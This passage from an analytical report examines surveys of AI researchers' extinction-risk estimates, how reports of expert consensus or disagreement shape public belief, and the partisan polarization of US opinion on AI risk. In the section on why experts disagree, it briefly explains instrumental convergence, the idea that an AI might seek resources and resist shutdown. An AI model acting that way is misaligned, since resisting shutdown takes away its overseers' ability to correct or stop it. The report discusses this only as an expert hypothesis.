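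Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts got some of its money from funders who consider extinction from AI a serious danger, and only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, so people with a special interest in the danger can't have produced the result.

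This answers the charge of bias well, but it also supports Dietterich's complaint about the lack of careful analysis. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, their 5% may be one of the "pseudo-opinions" that Elsey and Moss warned about in public polls. They may have written it just to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The format of a question can greatly affect the answers. In an earlier forecasting study, one group of respondents was given the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills a person, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given without this prompt. Grace points out that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who believed the risk was tiny would have entered 0% or 1% on her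 survey rather than 5%.

She also concedes that it isn't clear what respondents were afraid of. The questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments. The answers therefore don't fully support a headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. The questions differ too much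 for a precise comparison, but researchers may well have become more cautious, so the 5% figure is best quoted with its date.

### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team valued researchers' answers as evidence of current attitudes, not as predictions. So it asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words.

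O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, less than a year after AI Impacts' survey. Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%).

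The team presents the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate, but the figure is partly a product of how the researchers sorted the answers. They used about 50 categories, with separate ones for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 12% of respondents, because one answer could count in several categories. Some of the 12% were probably thinking of smaller problems, so the share who worry most about losing control of AI lies between 3.4% and 12%. With so many categories, no worry could get a large share, and existential risk got about a third as many mentions as the most common one.

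The AI Impacts and UCL surveys can both be right, because a person's biggest worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and be certain that AI will spread lies during elections, yet name misinformation as her biggest worry because it is already happening and she can do something about it. She would be a typical respondent in the AI Impacts survey and among the 97% in the UCL survey who didn't mention extinction.

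AI Impacts' own results suggest that many researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked only seventh. If UCL had asked these researchers its question, perhaps few of them would have named extinction either. The Argument's poll of voters found a similar gap, with far more people thinking extinction likely than ranking AI among their most important issues.

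Neither group is a perfect sample of AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analyzed responses from only about 4% of the people they contacted, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. Before writing its questions, each team also had an opinion about how much attention extinction deserves.

### Why experts disagree

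*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which found that their beliefs tend to fall into two groups. The first treats AI as a tool that people control. Experts who believe future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can turn it off if it misbehaves and that people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The second treats AI as an agent that could escape control, and experts who hold this view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

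Much of the dispute concerns an idea called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and impossible to achieve after being switched off. An AI with a harmless goal might therefore seek resources and resist shutdown without anyone having designed it to. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which is lower than his results show.)

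Field suggests that skeptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its conclusions, but his evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks. About ten respondents, roughly 9% of the sample, worked in AI safety, and Field recruited most of them through a safety fellowship. They knew the concepts and were very worried, so they could account for much of the correlation. Field also had his respondents read short texts, some about the dangers of AI, and found no clear change in their opinions, though his sample was too small to detect a modest one.

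Experts' views also overlap, so it would be wrong to picture two hostile camps. Field found that 77% of his respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because a danger can deserve serious work even if the loudest warnings exaggerate it.

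### What reports of agreement do to public belief

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of expert agreement with messages about climate change. Most Americans underestimate how many climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that correcting this mistake starts a chain of other changes, which they call the gateway belief model:

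1. A consensus message, such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening", raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. People who now see more agreement become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it.
3. People who are more convinced and more worried give more support to action against it.

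In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with a control group. Those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more convinced and worried, and then more supportive of action. In 2019 the team repeated the experiment with about 6,300 people and found the same pattern, but personal beliefs changed much less than perceived agreement did.

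Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, reanalyzed the 2015 data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He pointed out that the original paper had left out the simplest test, comparing the final beliefs of people who saw the message with those of people who didn't. He found no significant difference between the two groups in belief in climate change or support for action.

The dispute depends on what the experiment randomized. Van der Linden and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the message, so the message must have caused the rise in perceived agreement. But they couldn't randomly assign how much each person's estimate rose. Trusting people might raise all their answers after reading a message from scientists, while suspicious people raise none. Perceived agreement and worry would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that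 their model predicts an indirect effect, which can exist even when the overall effect is too small to detect.

*A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), by Bojana Večkalov and colleagues, reported a later, much larger experiment in which some of 10,527 participants saw messages about the consensus. The standard message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and various beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. Worry rose by 0.05, which could have been chance, and the message didn't directly increase support for public action. A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccines, by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), also found a larger effect on perceived agreement (0.55) than on belief (0.12).

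Consensus messages therefore change beliefs, but Kahan was right to doubt that they have much effect on policy. Their effect on people's own beliefs is roughly an eighth to a fifth as large as their effect on perceived agreement, and their other effects are smaller still. A campaigner who tests a consensus message only by asking people how many experts agree will greatly overestimate its value. By the formula given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.05 on worry would take about 6,400 people per group.

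Kahan also objects that a listener can accept that experts agree and still decide that the people in the survey aren't experts. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues found that people were more likely to consider a scientist with impressive credentials an expert when his conclusion suited their own outlook. With AI, one person could easily dismiss the company researchers because they have money at stake, and another could dismiss the professors because they haven't seen the newest systems.

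### Why AI has no equivalent of the 97%

The climate message relies on a yes-or-no question that nearly all climate scientists answer the same way. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. The closest equivalent is a 2022 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, of researchers who study how computers process language. In it, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

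Asking experts for probabilities avoids forcing them into two groups, but it doesn't provide a natural cutoff for counting who agrees. An expert who says 3% and one who says 8% might disagree very little, and both might want the same precautions, but a reporter who counts everyone above 5% as "worried" puts them on opposite sides.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat that people should address. It cites the hundreds of signatures on the extinction statement and AI Impacts' finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave less than 10%. The claim could still be true, since someone who sees a 3% chance of extinction may well call it a significant threat. But that depends on how much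 risk a person will tolerate, and the 38% figure doesn't measure how many researchers feel that way.

AI researchers agree more about what to do than about how large the risk is. In AI Impacts' survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. A campaigner who wants an honest consensus message could use that figure. It might be less persuasive than the 97% consensus cited for climate change, and it supports research rather than a ban.

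Telling people what experts think could also make them less worried. The climate message raises concern because people initially underestimate how much experts agree, but the public seems more worried about AI than researchers are. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 possible harms, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the harms overall as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, rated existential risks in particular as more likely, and wanted slower development. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than other kinds but would do more damage.

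The experts in that study were a small fraction of the 8,000 whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues contacted, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also didn't ask voters what they thought experts believed. An accurate report of expert opinion will reassure voters who overestimate how frightened experts are, but alarm those who think nearly all experts dismiss the danger. Researchers should ask voters about these assumptions before testing any message about expert opinion on AI.

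### What reports of disagreement do

In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen gave Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even modest disagreement reduced support for acting on it. People may assume that if some experts have doubts, it makes sense to wait.

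If hearing about disagreement makes people worry less about AI, opponents of regulation can benefit just by pointing to the real disagreement among experts, without having to win the argument. But it would be a mistake to worry less for that reason. The danger may be greater when some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and others at 40% than when all of them put it at 2%.

News stories often present disagreement by quoting one expert on each side. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested the effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many experts on a panel took each side of several issues. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side, and they perceived less agreement among the experts, even on issues where the count showed an overwhelming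 majority. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

The comments misled participants even though they could see the correct numbers. Two people arguing are probably easier to imagine than a count, so readers may give both sides similar weight. A reporter therefore can't fully correct a misleading pair of quotations by adding a sentence about the majority.

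A balanced debate about climate change hides the fact that most experts are on one side, while a balanced debate about AI can hide the experts in the middle. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and considers the chance practically zero. A television producer would want both on a program, but most researchers hold neither view.

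Coverage can also make experts look more united than they are. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) described the reaction to Coxon's resignation. The page's headline was that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Several well-known researchers did back it, including Hubinger and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at a US government AI center. But contrasting them with a Pentagon official could leave readers thinking that scientists are on one side and politicians on the other. The headline left out the many AI researchers who would also have disagreed with Coxon.

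### One survey described three ways

Accurate reports of AI Impacts' results can still leave readers with very different impressions. Answers to the first question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. An invented set of estimates from ten researchers, with the same median and mean, helps show why the impressions differ: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 78%.

| Description | What a reader may infer | What the reader misses |
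|---|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers say the chance is 5% or more" | Half the field is alarmed and the other half isn't | Many answers are close to 5%, and some are far above it |
| "On average, AI researchers put the chance at 16%" | A typical researcher sees a risk of about one in six | Seven of the ten gave a lower number |
| A debate between the researcher who says 78% and the one who says 0% | Experts are evenly split between doom and safety | Eight of the ten hold views in between |

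It would be just as true to replace the first description with "half of AI researchers say the chance is 5% or less". Both sentences report the same median, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Some readers will also confuse the two percentages and think that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

The average depends heavily on a few people. Without the researcher who said 78%, it would fall from 16.2% to 9.3%, while the median would stay at 5%. That is a good reason to distrust the average if the highest answers were careless. But a reader who considers each of the ten researchers equally likely to be right should use the average as their own estimate. A reader who used the median would ignore the possibility that the most worried researchers know something the others don't.

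Because the debate gives no number, readers have to come up with their own. A reader who splits the difference between 0% and 78% gets 39%, far above both the median and the mean. Another may decide that nobody knows anything and stop thinking about the question. Koehler's results suggest that adding all ten estimates would help only partly.

How the result is described could determine whether it makes people more or less worried. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys from around the same time, participants put the chance of extinction at 13.5% on average before they saw any warning. Both "5%" and "16%" accurately describe the same expert survey, but someone who starts at 13.5% has a reason to lower their estimate after hearing the first figure and to raise it after hearing the second.

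### Choices for an honest reporter

A reporter with room for one sentence can avoid most of these problems by giving two points of the distribution instead of one. For example, on AI Impacts' first question, about half of the researchers answered 5% or less and nearly half answered 10% or more. That is as short as the usual headline and shows that many researchers consider the danger small and many others don't.

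The sentence also needs a date and an accurate description of the outcome. The reporter should write "extinction or permanent disempowerment", though it is clumsy, because "extinction" alone is wrong. If there is room, the reporter should also say how the researchers chose their sample and what share of those invited replied, since a 15% response rate matters more to the reader than the fact that thousands took part.

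Individual estimates need the same care. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists some high ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. These numbers shouldn't be listed side by side, because Williams's estimate assumes a future he may not expect. Hubinger's 10% was for the next decade, while the researchers who answered AI Impacts' first question had no time limit, so his estimate is less ordinary than it looks next to their results.

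Signatures on an open letter don't show what share of experts agree with it, and the letter may not express the view a reporter has in mind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter about slowing automated AI research, doesn't mention extinction, so a reporter shouldn't count its signatories as people who expect it.

Choosing which experts to ask is harder. A survey of everyone who publishes on AI includes many people who have never studied catastrophic risk, while a survey of safety researchers consists largely of people who chose the field because they were already worried. A reporter can give both results and explain why they differ, whereas averaging them would hide the reason.

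A reporter who wants to quote an expert alongside survey results could interview someone near the median, who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth preventing. Such a person is less entertaining on television than someone who predicts catastrophe or dismisses the risk. But readers rarely hear this view defended, even though it fits the survey results better than either extreme does.

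## Anticipating party leaders and political polarization

People who can't tell which AI experts to believe can still look to their party's leaders. Political scientists call a leader's position a party cue when supporters use it to form their own. On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump gave Republicans a clear cue by calling fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing program. If voters follow these leaders, the same warning from the same messenger could affect Democrats and Republicans quite differently.

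### How leaders' positions become voters' beliefs

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this process in 1992 in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. It has three steps:

1. People receive messages from politicians, mostly through the news. Those who follow politics closely receive many more than those who don't.
2. They accept some messages and reject others. People who know which side a politician is on tend to accept what their own side says and reject what the other side says.
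3. When a pollster asks a question, they put together an answer from whatever messages come to mind at that moment.

The third step assumes that few people have a fixed opinion on most issues. This fits Annenberg's finding that people's answers about AI were unstable when it interviewed the same people twice.

If leaders of both parties say that AI could cause a catastrophe, attentive Democrats and Republicans each hear this from someone they trust, so concern rises in both parties. If Republican leaders then start to call the danger a hoax, attentive Republicans have a reason to worry less, while attentive Democrats reject the message and stay worried. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the prediction that when party leaders polarize, their attentive supporters do too, but inattentive ones don't.

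Voters don't follow their leaders on everything. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether conservatives doubted climate change, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Many people probably learn what to think about evolution from their church or family. Extinction from AI seems more like climate change, because few people grew up with a view on it and most of what people know about it comes from the news.

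### Experiments on following the party

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the best-known experiment on party cues, Geoffrey Cohen tested whether students would support a welfare program that contradicted their principles if their party backed it. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a proposed state program. One version of the program was more generous than any that existed, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus food stamps, medical insurance and college tuition. The other was harsher than any that existed, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months.

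Half of the students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the program and 10% of Republicans did. The other half read the reverse. All the students then rated their own support from 1 to 7.

| Students | Own party supports the program | Own party opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

The content of the program had no detectable effect on whether liberals or conservatives preferred it. Liberals backed even the harsh program when Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed even the lavish one when Republicans did. But when asked what had shaped their opinion, the students rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.25. Pollsters therefore can't rely on people to report whether Trump influenced their views on AI.

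In a later experiment in the same paper, the party's position changed what students assumed the program would do and which moral values they thought were at stake, which suggests how the cue works. Similarly, a Republican who hears Democrats talk about "AI safety" might take it to mean more bureaucracy, and a Democrat who hears Republicans attack it might take it to mean a check on billionaires.

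Party cues are probably weaker outside the laboratory than Cohen's results suggest. He chose students who were unusually partisan, and the articles quoted politicians giving reasons for their positions, so the students received arguments along with the cue. He analyzed answers from 72 students, too few to reliably detect an effect of the program's content smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Every student in this first experiment learned the parties' positions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from following one's own party and how much from opposing the other.

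*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used positions Trump had actually taken instead of made-up endorsements. During his first presidential campaign, Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, including abortion, guns, health care and climate change, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they randomly assigned about 1,300 Americans to three groups. One group was told that Trump had taken the liberal position, for example that he supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Another was told that he had taken the conservative position, and a control group answered the same questions with no mention of him.

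Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard Trump held. Self-described conservatives were among the most likely to accept a liberal policy attributed to him, along with strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* notes that Barber and Pope found that Barack Obama's positions also influenced Democrats, though less strongly.

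Barber and Pope's finding about people who know little can be reconciled with Zaller's expectation that attentive people follow their leaders most. Everyone in an experiment hears the cue, but in daily life inattentive people often miss it. The table illustrates this with invented rates for two groups of Republicans after a remark by Trump.

| Republicans who follow politics | Hear the remark in daily life | Adopt it if they hear it | Change their view in daily life | Change their view in an experiment |
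|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Rarely | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |

The inattentive group looks twice as easy to influence in the experiment but changes much less in daily life. Daily life becomes more like the experiment when almost everyone hears a remark. A president calling catastrophic AI risk a hoax may reach nearly that many people, but a senator's statement about testing rules doesn't.

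### When information weakens the cue

Adam Berinsky's 2009 experiment with 4,019 American adults suggests that facts and party cues both matter. He asked them about using military force in South Korea. Support was 12% to 22% higher when people heard that both parties favored it than when they heard that both opposed it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the expected casualties shifted support by 5% to 12%.

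In 2011, the political scientist John Bullock found an even larger role for facts. In two experiments, a description of the policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as the position of their party's leaders did. But Bullock pointed out that people rarely see even a modest description of a policy. Most coverage reports who supports and who opposes it.

More recently, Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested what makes voters think for themselves. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* reports that clear policy information made people less likely to follow party cues, but encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. Describing what a proposed law would do is therefore probably more useful than telling an audience to ignore the politicians and keep an open mind about AI.

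This advice is easier to follow for a law than for a forecast. A campaigner can explain in a paragraph that a law would require independent tests before a company releases a model, and voters can decide whether they like the idea. They can't judge a prediction of extinction that way. Cohen expected party cues to be strongest when people can interpret a subject in several ways and see their party as relevant to it. People have always been able to interpret extinction from AI in several ways, and presidential remarks make them more likely to see their party as relevant to it.

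Voters are also less willing to follow their party when they think somebody paid for its position. In three survey experiments, Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, told some participants that their party had taken a position because of lobbying and campaign donations. The party's endorsement then influenced them significantly less. AI companies and their investors fund political groups, so opponents can easily raise this suspicion about politicians who side with the companies. But donors who worry about AI safety also spend money on politics, and a campaigner who brings up the industry's money can expect questions about those donors.

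### How one party's support can push away the other

A warning can become less persuasive to Republicans because Democrats have adopted it, even if no Republican leader has spoken against it. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this happened with climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of Americans' climate skepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They also used software to track how often news stories contained messages about climate change from each party's leaders.

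Skepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic leaders' messages in favor of climate science became more common. According to Big Think, changes in public opinion didn't predict later changes in the messages, so Democratic politicians were probably not just reacting to Republican voters. Something else could still have caused both, such as a proposed law that prompted Democrats to speak and Republicans to worry about its cost. But Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican, and the results supported their conclusion that Democratic messages contributed to Republican skepticism.

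Big Think mentions research that found a similar effect among Democrats before the Iraq War. Democratic leaders sent mixed messages, but their voters could still take a Republican president's enthusiasm for the war as a reason to oppose it. Similarly, liberals could become more worried about AI because Trump embraces it, even if no Democratic leader tells them to worry.

These findings present a problem for anyone who wants a politician to deliver a warning, because a famous Democrat can bring it to millions of Democrats but also mark it as a Democratic cause. Two messengers, one from each party, may be more useful than one famous partisan, especially if the organizer wants the issue to last through several elections.

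### The gap that opened between liberals and conservatives

Liberals and conservatives used to worry about AI ending humanity to roughly the same degree. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' concern fell by 1, which is well within the range of chance. If each poll had included about 400 conservatives, a real change of up to about 6 points in either direction could have produced the same result. The series therefore shows polarization but no clear sign of backfire, since conservatives were about as worried as before. Backfire is still possible, because nobody knows how worried conservatives would have been without the warnings.

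Comparing only two years can also miss changes in between. A YouGov poll of 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023 found that 46% of all Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Concern among conservatives may also have fallen and then risen back to near its starting level. These figures don't separate liberals from conservatives, so they can't show when the gap opened.

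Other polls found that Republicans and Democrats held similar views of AI well into 2025. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of just over 5,000 people, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, they called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

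By February 2026, Democrats and Republicans were clearly divided over AI companies, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The table lists the main results in order. Pew groups independents with the party they lean toward, and YouGov's figures are for liberals and conservatives rather than Democrats and Republicans.

| When | What people said | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
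|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
| October 2025 | AI is highly risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly (Pew) | 65% | 53% |
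| By mid-September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |

### Why some polls show agreement and others division

The agreement between Republicans and Democrats that Pew found in June 2025 may be temporary. In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats. Over the next two years, Republicans' concern fell by 9 points and Democrats' rose by 5, so Pew may have interviewed the two groups while their levels of concern were crossing.

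Pew's and YouGov's results show changes of similar speed. In Pew's surveys, Democrats gained 14 points on Republicans in about two years, or 7 points a year. In YouGov's, liberals gained 20 points on conservatives in a little under three and a half years, or about 6 points a year. The outcomes differed because Republicans started far ahead in Pew's surveys, so the parties ended up agreeing, while liberals and conservatives started about even in YouGov's and ended up divided. If Pew's trend had continued to September 2026, Democrats would have been about 10 points more concerned than Republicans. But two surveys aren't enough to establish a trend, and Pew may find that the parties still agree.

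The questions also measure different things. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life may be thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or children's overuse of chatbots. Republicans and Democrats can therefore have different worries and still be equally worried overall. YouGov asks only about extinction, so one side's other worries can't make up for a lack of concern about it.

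Opinions of companies depend partly on the companies' politics. In Axios and Harris Poll's annual reputation survey, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so the gap is not directly comparable to YouGov's 17-point gap. The gap also grew for several other technology companies, including Nvidia and Meta.

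Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties, although its leader warns about catastrophe at least as often as OpenAI's does. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' figures can't show whether that dispute kept Republicans from warming to Anthropic as they had to OpenAI. But if the scores mainly reflected beliefs about the danger of AI, the gap between the parties should have been similar for both companies.

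A better opinion of a company does not make people believe its warnings. In May, Republicans rated OpenAI higher than Democrats did, but two months later the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unmoved by warnings from Sam Altman and other company leaders. They may like OpenAI for its success and jobs, which would give them no reason to believe its warnings of extinction.

Democrats and Republicans can disagree about AI policy even when they agree about the danger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Officials from both parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about whether the government should regulate it. That disagreement shrank after the release of ChatGPT, as support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and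 from 75% to 84% among Democrats. A pollster who asks only about regulation could easily mistake a long-standing disagreement about the size of government for a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether Trump's remark caused the gap

Trump's "hoax" remark came too late to explain YouGov's result. YouGov had published its figures by September 15, one day after the remark, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before he spoke. Pew's February survey and Axios' May figures show that the parties had divided over AI companies months earlier. The gap in worry about extinction could have opened at any time from 2023 to early September 2026.

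POLITICO's poll is less useful for judging the remark because it ran from September 13 to 15. In that poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken afterward, found a wider gap between the parties, but it asked how serious AI's risks are in general, so the wider gap may come from the question rather than from Trump.

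Trump could still have influenced opinion earlier. His administration had favored AI companies since returning to office in January 2025, and Axios suggests that his embrace of the technology may be reassuring some Republicans. That embrace may also have alarmed Democrats, as Merkley and Stecula's findings about climate change would lead us to expect. Alarm among Democrats fits YouGov's series better, since liberals were the ones who changed.

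The bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar is an unlikely cause of a rise this large. Most voters never hear about a bill unless it comes close to passing, and the attentive liberals who hear about one from Sanders are probably already worried about AI companies. The bill could matter more as a cue to Republicans if the news often presents the danger of AI as one of Sanders's causes.

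Trump's position has also become harder to follow. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". A Republican who wants to agree with the president could conclude from these remarks that the danger is imaginary, that it is real but manageable, or that it is real but regulation would make things worse.

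Other prominent conservatives disagree with Trump outright. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In Zaller's account, attentive supporters divide along party lines when each party's leaders send a consistent message, and Republican leaders haven't sent one on AI. That may be one reason conservatives are still about as worried as they were in 2023.

### Other explanations for the gap

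Liberals may worry more because they don't trust the people now in charge of preventing a disaster. In 2024, with Joe Biden in the White House, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew. By February 2026 that share had risen to 74%, while among Republicans it had fallen from 70% to 61%. People seem to trust the government more with AI when their own party runs it.

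If this is the explanation, liberals didn't need a cue about extinction to become more worried. They could think AI itself was no more dangerous than before but expect Trump's administration to handle it badly. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation, since Democrats' distrust rose by 20 points and liberals' worry by 19. But if so, Republicans' growing confidence should have made conservatives less worried, and their concern hardly changed.

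Conservatives' concern could have barely changed because two opposing influences nearly canceled out. Suppose that three years of warnings and news raised everyone's concern by 9 points, while party politics raised liberals' concern by another 10 and lowered conservatives' by 10. Liberals would go from 42% to 61% and conservatives from 45% to 44%, as YouGov found. Many other combinations would give the same result, including one in which conservatives ignored both the warnings and the politicians.

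Distrust of AI companies is another possibility, though it changed less than distrust of the government. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65%, while the share of Republicans fell from 60% to 53%. In early 2024, Edelman found that Republicans trusted AI companies less than Democrats did. Since then, several technology leaders have grown close to Trump, and people may now judge the companies by their leaders' ties to him.

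Some of the difference may come from political values rather than parties. In Britain, where Trump and Sanders are not party leaders, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see AI's benefits more favorably than those with left-wing views. In any country, a person who generally trusts business and dislikes regulation may be slower to see AI as a threat. These values change slowly, so they can't easily explain why American liberals and conservatives were equally worried in 2023. But people may have needed time to learn enough about AI to connect it with their values.

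Age could also matter. Young Americans lean left, and in the Harris Poll's survey, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and pay for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials. If concerns about jobs and pay made young people more worried about AI, liberals as a group would become more worried too. YouGov could check this by comparing liberals and conservatives of the same age.

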